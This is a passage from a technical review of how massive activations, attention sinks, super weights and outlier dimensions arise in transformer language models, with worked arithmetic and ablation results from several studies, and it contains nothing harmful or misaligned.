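Here s is a trigger direction shared by all the dimensions that spike, and λ(k) is very large only for those dimensions. A token whose vector lines up with s therefore produces a spike in all of them at once. The ratios between the spikes are fixed because they depend only on λ(k). Other tokens have almost no component along s, so they produce no spikes.

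Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that only Llama 2 7B came close to satisfying it. In QwQ-32B, SiLU reduced the vector to about 12% of its length and changed its direction so much that the cosine similarity between input and output was only 0.30.

Their alternative follows a single coordinate i of the input. As its value x becomes large, the output approaches

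m ≈ x² × Σ α(j) × w(j)

where w(j) is the direction of neuron j's output vector. For positive x, the coefficient α(j) is g(j,i) × u(j,i) × |d(j)| if g(j,i) is positive, and zero otherwise, since SiLU then silences the neuron. The output is still quadratic, but the formula no longer requires SiLU to leave every neuron's input unchanged.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the important coordinate is number 894 of 2,048. In one test with five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate, and the next largest value was 1.0. Squaring the values amplifies this moderate difference, raising the ratio from about 8.6 to about 73.

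Almost all of this effect comes from a single neuron. Neuron 1417, one of 8,192 in the block, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients α(j). Its output vector is concentrated on the few dimensions that spike. In the other five models, two or three neurons share this role. A search for important neurons at the last token of a prompt, such as the one by Shilov and colleagues, could easily miss these neurons because their extreme effect occurs mostly at the first token.

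To test the coordinate's role, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors that contained a few very large numbers. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. This shows that a large value in coordinate 894 is enough to produce massive activations, but not that real tokens need a large value there to produce them.

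The normalisation before the MLP block also contributes to massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to layer 7. After normalising each token's vector, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. In layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated on the coordinates with the largest scales, so it comes out much longer than other tokens' vectors. The MLP block then amplifies it further and is the main source of the spike.

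The study attributes massive activations to a single layer in each model it examined. That may be slightly too strong as a general rule, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify two blocks in neighbouring layers that create the spikes in Qwen2.5 7B. In both accounts, the activations originate in one or two early layers rather than building up gradually.

### Why the first token triggers it

Almost any token will produce massive activations if it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 produced them. Across the models they tested, most of the exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had hardly changed during training. Tokens that produced massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

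The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is the same linear function of its own normalised vector in every prompt. The early attention blocks can use this fixed function to push nearly any first token towards the trigger direction s.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same direction in a similar way. In the early layers, several heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before. This puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token, so the same linear functions push them towards s.

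### From the early layers to the late ones

Once the spike is in the residual stream, it persists without being renewed. In the spiking dimensions, the outputs of later blocks are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so its value stays almost constant through the middle of the model. This explains the long plateau that Sun, Chen and colleagues observed.

Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of layer 31 does this. In Qwen2.5 14B, four of the last seven attention and MLP blocks do it together. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could therefore miss massive activations that were present through most of the model.

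### What normalisation does to a spike

A spike has most of its effect through the normalisation that precedes each block. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one is 1,000. The root mean square is

√[(4,095 × 1² + 1,000²) / 4,096] ≈ 15.7

The model divides every coordinate by this number. The spike becomes about 63.9, and the ordinary coordinates shrink to about 0.064. Without the spike, the divisor would be 1 and the ordinary coordinates would stay at 1. The ordinary coordinates carry the token's information to the next block, which now receives them at about a sixteenth of their usual strength.

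Making the spike larger barely changes its normalised value. A spike of 2,000 would have a normalised value of 64.0, because no coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector can exceed √4,096 = 64 before the learned scales are applied. The ordinary coordinates would shrink by half again. This limit may also help explain why Dettmers and colleagues found values in the tens rather than the thousands. They measured the inputs to the attention and MLP matrices, and in most current models most of those inputs have already been normalised.

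The same arithmetic makes different tokens look alike. If two such vectors have the same spike of 1,000 but unrelated signs in all the other coordinates, their cosine similarity is 1,000,000 / 1,004,095, or 0.996, compared with about zero without the spike. The blocks that follow therefore receive almost the same vector for both tokens.

Real models behave this way. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations differed from one another before the block that creates those activations, but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B also kept nearly the same direction across unrelated prompts. Qwen3-4B does not place a special marker at the start of the text, so this can't be because the first token is always the same.

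### How a spike becomes an attention sink

An attention head computes its keys from normalised vectors. Tokens with massive activations have nearly identical normalised vectors, so they also have nearly identical keys in any given head, whatever the prompt. Training can therefore adjust the head's queries to match that one key.

Heads need such a target because their attention weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose a head gives a score of −6 to each of 1,000 ordinary tokens and 2 to the sink. The sink receives 75% of the attention, and each ordinary token receives about 0.025%. If one token is relevant and scores 8, it takes 99.7% and the sink is left with about 0.25%. The fixed key thus works as a threshold. The head retrieves information from a token that scores well above the sink, and otherwise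 it mostly attends to the sink.

The scores in real models resemble this example. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. From layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear, many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, so those tokens received most of the attention.

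Only some attention heads have a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the query and key vectors of different heads and found that queries lie closer to the sink token's fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens in sink heads, but not in other heads. When sink heads attend to ordinary tokens, those tokens are mostly nearby, so the sink may help these heads ignore distant text.

What a head retrieves from the sink is also nearly constant. One can split a head's output into the part that comes from the sink tokens and the part that comes from all the others:

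output = Σ(sinks) p(i) × v(i) + Σ(others) p(i) × v(i)

where p(i) is the attention paid to token i and v(i) is the value vector that the head takes from it. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink part, from "Summer" and the first full stop, was almost the same at every token. In effect, the head was adding a constant vector.

A sink is therefore a hub in one sense, because many heads at almost every later token attend to it. But a graph that counted attention as communication would exaggerate the sink's role. For example, one of the heads that Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six tasks attends mostly to the beginning marker, so much of what it retrieves may be the same for every prompt.

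### How closely sinks depend on spikes

The mechanism suggests that removing the spike would remove the sink. Mao and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token just before the block that creates the spike. They then measured the share of attention the first token received in the next layer, averaged over all heads and all tokens in ten sentences.

When the coordinate had its original value of about 8.8, the first token received 89% of the attention. When Mao and colleagues set it to −7.5 or lower, that share fell to about 46% and the massive activations disappeared. The change was abrupt and almost the same in every sentence, which is good evidence that the coordinate can switch the sink off.

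However, the share stayed near 89% for every value of coordinate 894 down to −2.5, including zero. If a large positive value were necessary, setting the coordinate to zero should have ended the sink. Other coordinates evidently keep the block active unless coordinate 894 is clearly negative. The account therefore seems right about what can produce a spike, but too simple about what a spike requires in real tokens.

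Some of the remaining 46% could come from the text being short rather than from a surviving sink. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If every token in a ten-token sentence divided its attention equally among those, the first token would receive 29% on average.

Other evidence suggests that sinks do not depend entirely on massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before that layer's MLP block creates the spike, so the sink must have an earlier cause. They suggest that the first token's vector has already settled into a fixed direction by then, and that the MLP block only makes it much larger. Models trained with other forms of normalisation can also have sinks without spikes, which the discussion of training covers.

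### A fixed bias or information about the input

An enormous value that is the same for every input works like a bias, a constant added by the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations behave this way by measuring how much they vary over 100 texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,278, with a standard deviation of only 15. An activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B varied much more relative to its average, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

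The massive activations are nearly constant relative to their size, but a standard deviation of 141 is still hundreds of times larger than that of an ordinary activation. Normalisation removes most of this variation, which could otherwise carry a lot of information. The standard deviations of the two massive activations are both 5.5% of their averages, as one would expect if the two values rise and fall together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise report that the ratios between massive activations are almost fixed.

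If the other coordinates are negligible, normalisation turns the average values of 2,557 and −1,507 into about 55.1 and −32.5. If both values are 5.5% larger, the divisor is also 5.5% larger, so the next block still receives about 55.1 and −32.5.

The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its vector depends only on the token itself. If every prompt begins with the same marker, the first token's massive activations must be identical every time. Massive activations at a later full stop could in principle reflect the preceding text, but after normalisation the vectors there are almost the same as the first token's.

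Even when the vector at a sink is constant, the attention a head gives it can vary. That attention depends on the current token and on whether anything else in the text is relevant, so the attention weights indicate whether the head found something. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this as a form of gating, in which the model uses the sink to reduce a head's contribution. A monitor that recorded only the massive activation would miss this signal.

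By contrast, the values of outlier dimensions that are large at most tokens vary with the input. In BERT, these values correlate with token frequency, so they contain at least a rough indication of how common a token is. In models trained for a particular task, some outlier dimensions contain much more information.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then found the dimension with the highest variance in the vectors that represent sentences, and used the training examples to choose a single threshold for it. They classified each sentence using only whether its value in that dimension was above or below the threshold.

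In GPT-2 this rule was almost as accurate as the full model. It scored 91.7% on film reviews, against 91.8% for the full model, and averaged 79.7% over the five tasks, against 81.9%. In Pythia-410M it matched the full model's 91.4% on one task but scored only 47.7% on another, where the full model reached 71.9%. The rule did much worse in BERT, where the average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, where it fell from 88.2% to 71.2%.

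These results show that a dimension with very large values can carry information, but they do not contradict the evidence that massive activations are constant. Rudman and colleagues studied one vector per sentence at the end of the model. In GPT-2, that vector could not have come from the first token, which receives no information from the rest of the review. They also defined outlier dimensions as those with at least five times the average variance, and a dimension can separate sentences only if its value varies between them.

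Training on the task may explain part of the result, because it rewards a model for making the two answers easy to tell apart in the final vector. If training makes a dimension differ strongly between the answers, that dimension's variance increases, and it is more likely to count as an outlier. Consistent with this, the accuracy of single dimensions was strongly correlated with their variance.

On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the highest-variance dimension in BERT scored 69.7%, compared with 90.1% for the full model. The outlier dimension with the fifth-highest variance had a relative loss of only 0.56% from the full model's score. Several dimensions can evidently contain the same answer, so success with one of them doesn't show that the model depends on it.

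## What breaks when hubs are removed

Ablation tests how much a model depends on its largest or best-connected units. Researchers have ablated anything from a single number to hundreds of units, and they usually compare the damage with what happens when other units are removed.

Many of the studies measure damage by perplexity,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(i)]

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If it gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, its perplexity would be 32,000.

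### Single weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single parameter to zero can multiply a language model's perplexity by about a thousand and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a parameter a super weight, and Llama-7B has one. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, an account of the same research, removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger than the super weight, did not have this effect.

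Each super weight is a single entry in the matrix that writes an MLP block's output to the residual stream, and it determines how strongly one neuron's activation contributes to one residual dimension. Yu and colleagues traced the spikes in the model's activations back to these weights. A weight has the same value for every input, so it can't by itself carry information about a particular text.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options:

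| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity in OLMo-1B rose 3,663-fold. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its predictions were almost as bad as giving every token the same probability.

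Size alone does not identify these weights. In five more models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, sometimes improving. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them had little effect.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their experiment does not establish this because they selected the weights differently in the two groups of models. For the first group they used positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for spikes in the activations, and for the second they ranked the weights by size. Llama-3-8B collapsed and the closely related Llama-3.1-8B did not, as one would expect if the selection method made the difference. The second group may well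 have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find.

The spikes come from nearly the same weights whatever the text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights were on the list for every passage, and no other weight was on it for more than 63.3% of them. This count doesn't measure the damage from removing a weight, so it doesn't show that all nine are indispensable.

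### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues set the scale γ and bias β of BERT's outlier dimensions to zero in every layer, so these dimensions were zero for every token at each layer's output. Disabling BERT-base's two outlier dimensions this way changes only 48 parameters, but it raised the model's perplexity on missing words from about 10 to 93. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions left it at about 10. Disabling RoBERTa's outlier dimensions raised its perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600.

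The position of the disabled parameters mattered as well as their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the largest scales or the largest biases wherever they occurred, again changing 48 numbers, BERT-base's perplexity rose only to about 15 or 31. Disabling one dimension across layers evidently does more harm than disabling the same number of large parameters scattered through the model.

The damage also depended on the task. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on each of eight language tasks, then disabled both outlier dimensions. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while disabling random pairs of dimensions changed them by at most 1.1 points. Disabling dimension 308 alone lowered scores by 23.4 points on judging how similar two sentences are, but by only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Disabling dimension 381 alone lowered them by 4.4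 and 22.2 points, respectively. If the two dimensions only kept the model running, one would expect disabling the same one to do more harm on every task. They may therefore carry different information.

The experiment can't separate the effects of losing a dimension's average value from those of losing its variation, because setting both γ and β to zero removes both. Setting γ to zero and β to the dimension's average would have removed only the variation.

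BERT could also be fine-tuned to perform nearly as well without its outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, the resulting scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than normal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

Dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, one of the two with massive activations, is even more sensitive. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed individual normalisation weights, the learned scales that multiply each coordinate of a block's input. Resetting the second layer's weight for dimension 2100 to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. The same change to either of two other dimensions, or to dimension 2100 in the first layer, changed perplexity by less than 0.01.

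A perplexity of 83,224 is much worse than the 32,000 the model would get by guessing equally among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so it was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens. But Zhao and colleagues had changed a weight without removing anything. Multiplying the same weight by ten also ruined the model, though less severely, with a perplexity of 4,363. This suggests that the trained weight is below 0.1 and damps the dimension. The model probably failed because the next block received far too much of one signal, not because it lacked information.

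### Massive activations set to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of what a hub contributes. They changed the massive activations of two models only at the layer where these activations first appear, then let the rest of the computation continue as normal. In one version of the test they set the activations to zero, and in the other they set each to its average over 100 texts.

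| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice tests. Three have two options and the other two normally have four, so guessing would average about 40%. With at most four activations set to zero, neither model did better than guessing. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance did not drop.

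Replacing massive activations with their means removes only their variation between texts, which would have to carry any information about a particular text. This replacement made almost no difference, so these models make no measurable use of such information in their massive activations. Setting the activations to zero also removes the means, and the models then fail completely, so they depend on the activations' constant average value.

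The test covers only the massive activations. How strongly heads attend to the sink can still vary from text to text, and the intervention does not prevent the model from using that variation.

Removing the constant massive activations also changes how heads distribute attention. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA3 8B, in which the first MLP block creates these activations. They deleted only that block's output at the first token, then counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers meet this criterion, but after the deletion none did in any layer.

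The deletion also ended compression, in which the vectors of all the tokens in a text seem to collapse towards a single direction in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. This measure fell to 0.02 in the intact model but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 after the deletion.

They also proved that massive activations must produce compression. Stack the token vectors into a matrix, and let σ² be the part of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction. Then

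σ² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others line up with the first. The total squared size is M + R. If the first vector has a length of 1,000 and 999 others have a length of 1, the strongest direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total, even if the 999 ordinary vectors all point in different directions.

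Compression in this sense therefore mostly reflects one very long vector. Neither its presence nor its removal shows that the other tokens have lost or regained information.

Some models create massive activations in more than one place. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, deleting one source only partly reduced compression, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to delete every source to eliminate it. An experimenter who removed only one source could therefore underestimate the activations' effect.

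### The top 1% of correlation hubs

Zheng and colleagues removed a larger group, the 1% of residual dimensions with the highest degree in their correlation graphs. They set these dimensions to zero for every token in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. Accuracy fell by between 45.4% and 69.8%. It fell by less than 1% when they set a random 1% of dimensions to zero, and by at least 20% when they did the same to the 1% with the highest activations.

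Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score, but another of their experiments makes the second reading much more likely. When they disabled the least connected quarter of dimensions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 11.73%, to just above 51%. The intact model must therefore have scored about 63% if the drop was in points, or about 58% if it was relative. Losing 57.5 points from 63% would leave about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while losing 57.5% of 58% would leave almost exactly 25%.

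If every model ended at chance, its original accuracy was 25% / (1 − drop):

| Model | Reported drop | Original accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

These are realistic scores for models of these sizes. The drops seem to grow with model size, probably because all five models fell to chance level and the larger ones started with higher scores, though larger models might instead depend more on their hubs.

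This is a severe effect from very few units, since 1% of a layer in the smallest model is only nine dimensions. But the experiment set the hubs to zero, and these hubs may include outlier dimensions or dimensions with massive activations. Zeroing such a dimension could cause the same collapse that Sun, Chen and colleagues produced, whether or not its connections matter. Setting the hubs to their mean values instead would distinguish the two explanations.

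Zheng and colleagues also disabled dimensions starting with the least connected. Disabling the bottom 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy by only 2.86%, but disabling about half reduced it to the level of guessing. If the top 1% did nearly all of the layer's work, the model should have survived the loss of the bottom half. It therefore needs the poorly connected dimensions as a group, even though it can lose some of them with little effect.

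### Groups of units that are active together

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging. It treats the recorded activity as a mixture of separate sources and estimates which units contribute to each. They call each group of units a functional network. They also call the units neurons, but each unit is one coordinate of the output that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these units.

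Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four categories, then disabled ten functional networks one at a time. The drop in accuracy depended little on the network's size. Disabling a 36-unit network lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 57.5%, while disabling a 72-unit network lowered it only to 84.7%. Two networks had 15 units each, and accuracy fell to 67.5% when one was disabled and to 84.8% when the other was.

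Disabling all ten networks together, which make up less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy on the news task to 55.6%. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.6% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in judging whether two questions have the same meaning fell less, from 87.6% to 81.0%. Disabling a random 15% of units reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points on every task.

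The ten networks for the news task have 366 members in total, but 2% of GPT-2's units is 184. The average disabled unit must therefore belong to at least about two networks. A few shared units may account for much of the damage caused by disabling several of the networks, and disabling those units separately would test this.

Two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, did even worse. Without its ten networks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0% on five of seven tasks, including film reviews, where random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers, rather than just losing the ability to tell a good review from a bad one. Liu, Gao and colleagues report the random control only for GPT-2.

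The reverse experiment kept the functional networks and disabled everything else in the MLP outputs. In Qwen2.5-3B, keeping only the units in ten networks, 1% to 3% of the total, left the model with a score of about 12% on the news task and below 1% on the others. Keeping 10% to 18% of the units, from a finer division into more networks, restored nearly normal performance on most tasks. So a small group of units can be necessary but far from sufficient, and the smallest set that kept the model working was several times larger than the set whose removal broke it. The attention blocks stayed intact throughout, so even the larger set did not produce this performance alone.

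### Attention heads

Early pruning studies suggested that models could do without most of their attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) could remove many heads from trained models, and reduce some layers to a single head, with little loss in performance. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads in one half of a translation model, and translation quality fell by 0.15 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word.

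Importance can be just as concentrated in language models, at least for particular abilities. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) identified attention heads that copy relevant facts from earlier in a long text. These retrieval heads were less than 5% of the total. Models without them failed to find the facts and made up answers, while removing other heads at random did not have this effect.

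The five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for school mathematics are an even smaller group, about 0.5% of the model's 1,024 heads. Replacing their outputs with the mean (mean ablation) did almost as much damage as setting them to zero (zero ablation), whereas replacing massive activations with their means did no damage. Most of what these heads contribute must therefore vary with the input, which makes them much better candidates than massive activations for doing part of the task's computation.

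Zhao and colleagues compared damage inside the heads with damage to the residual stream. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 on six languages and looked for the dimensions of the attention matrices whose weights had changed least. They then perturbed ten dimensions at a time and measured perplexity:

| Dimensions perturbed | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten least-changed, inside heads | 29.8 | 8.4 |
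| Ten random, inside heads | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Ten least-changed, residual stream | 66.8 | 6,945 |
| Ten random, residual stream | 6.8 | 5.9 |

A few heads contain most of the sensitive head dimensions, so some heads contribute more to general language ability than others. But removing dimensions from the residual stream did far more damage than removing them inside heads, especially in the larger model. Every later block reads the residual stream, whereas a dimension inside a head affects the rest of the model only through that head's output. The difference in damage therefore reflects where the dimensions are in the network as well as how important they are.

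### Removing several features together

In Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that removing features together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. If a few hubs controlled a network, one might instead expect each to make a contribution that nothing else could replace. The ratio of joint to summed damage was 0.74 for 20 pairs of features and 0.59 for seven triples with related functions. If the three features in a triple had equal effects, the second would add about half as much damage as the first, and the third about 30% as much.

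Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but a low ratio can also occur when every signal is necessary. Suppose a later feature needs signals from both A and B. Removing either one silences it, and removing the second adds no damage, so the ratio is 0.5. With three necessary signals, the ratio is 0.33. If the later feature instead needs only one of the two signals, removing either alone does nothing, but removing both silences it. The joint damage is then greater than the sum of the individual damages, so redundancy of this kind raises the ratio above 1.

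An eighth triple also gives no support to the idea that low ratios come from copies of the same information. Its features came from two different functions, DNA repair and cell division, so they should have had less information in common and a ratio closer to 1. Their ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for related features, though one triple is very little evidence.

GPT-2 is a better example of dimensions backing each other up. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled its most damaging dimension by zeroing the weights that write to it in each MLP block, and perplexity rose only from about 20 to 25, a factor of 1.25. Disabling six dimensions together raised perplexity more than 300-fold, whereas six separate factors of 1.25 would multiply to less than fourfold. The remaining dimensions apparently compensated for the loss of one but not for the loss of six.

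Testing these units one at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of the group. In Geneformer, adding up the separate effects would overestimate a group's importance, because it would count some of the damage more than once.

### What the damaged models could still do

A model that produces nonsense after an ablation may still contain most of what it learned. Without its two super weights, OLMo-7B had a perplexity of 42,024 and could no longer generate coherent text, yet it answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The test counts whichever of four given answers has the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. Much of the knowledge needed to rank the answers had survived. In OLMo-1B, removing the super weights reduced accuracy almost to chance, so the damage to knowledge can vary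 widely between models.

Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from LLaMA2. They perturbed the 1% of parameters that had changed least during fine-tuning, and perplexity rose to 73,408 on Chinese text and 31,760 on English. After they trained the damaged model on 2,000 Chinese samples, its perplexity fell to 6.3 on Chinese and 13.9 on English. The English figure was slightly better than the 15.0 they measured after perturbing the 1% of parameters that had changed most.

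Zhao and colleagues conclude that the sensitive 1% encodes general rules of language, which the model relearned from Chinese. But 2,000 samples of Chinese could hardly teach a model English vocabulary and grammar. Most of its English must have survived in the other 99% of parameters, but the model couldn't use it until training returned the damaged parameters to suitable values. When Zhao and colleagues kept the damaged parameters fixed during training, even 50,000 samples lowered the English perplexity only to 1,276.

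*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by creating a new circuit distributed over many weights, rather than by replacing the missing one. Other weights could therefore take over the super weight's function, even though it was indispensable to the model as originally trained.

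Removing a unit can therefore show that a trained model cannot run without it, but this is a weaker claim than saying the unit does the computation for a task. The stronger claim requires evidence that the unit's contribution changes with the input, for example that mean ablation does nearly as much harm as zero ablation, and that removing the unit harms that task more than others. Massive activations fail the first test, and Zheng and colleagues' correlation hubs have not yet been tested this way. The five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B pass it, but they were selected for one ability and are not hubs for the whole model.

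## How training produces massive activations, and models trained without them

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not whether training had to create that dependence. To find out, researchers change one part of the design, train a model from scratch, and check whether massive activations and attention sinks still appear. Several models trained this way predict text as well as ordinary ones, although their largest activations are in the hundreds or below instead of the thousands.

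### When massive activations appear

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. At regular intervals they divided the largest activation in each layer by the layer's median. No model had massive activations at the start. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. Because 83 is far below the usual threshold of about 1,000 for a massive activation, they tracked the largest activation whatever its size.

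In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined. In the middle layers it kept rising, more and more slowly, until training stopped. One formula fits both patterns:

f(t) = A × e^(−λx) × ln(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, and the five constants differ between layers. When λ is close to zero, the curve is almost purely logarithmic, and when λ is larger, it peaks and then falls towards K. The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers.

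Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the constants from the architecture alone. Their best predictions explained 85% of the variation in K, the final level, but only about 6% of the variation in γ, which strongly affects when the peak occurs. Architecture therefore seems to be a much better predictor of how large massive activations become than of when they appear.

Even the prediction of K is weaker than it looks. The 188 layers come from nine models of one family, so unless the researchers held out whole models, they tested their predictor on layers from the same models that supplied its training data. In layers still rising when training stopped, K also describes a later decline that nobody has observed.

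### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained many versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, usually changing one thing at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, although the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens in their appendix would come to only 10 billion. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

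| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
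| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

The standard design normalises the input to each block but not the output, so nothing limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Sandwich normalisation also normalises the output, which caps what a block can add to any dimension at √4,096 = 64 unless the normalisation's learned scales are large. With that cap, a spike of 3,818 would require at least 60 of the model's 64 blocks to add the maximum to the same dimension with the same sign.

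The QKNorm version normalises the queries and keys instead of the attention block's whole input. The model then computes its values from the unnormalised stream, so a spike would enter them at full size. The largest activation fell to 92, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret as evidence that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately. It caps a large coordinate without shrinking the others, so a spike can no longer turn a token's vector into the near-constant vector that heads use as a target. The sink ratio nevertheless rose to 61.0%. Heads still attended heavily to the first token, so training must have made that token distinctive in some other way.

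Some of these models may still have massive activations by the usual definition, but the published results do not include the median activations needed to check. Sandwich normalisation alone reduced the spike about sevenfold, and adding QKNorm took it below the definition's minimum magnitude of 100.

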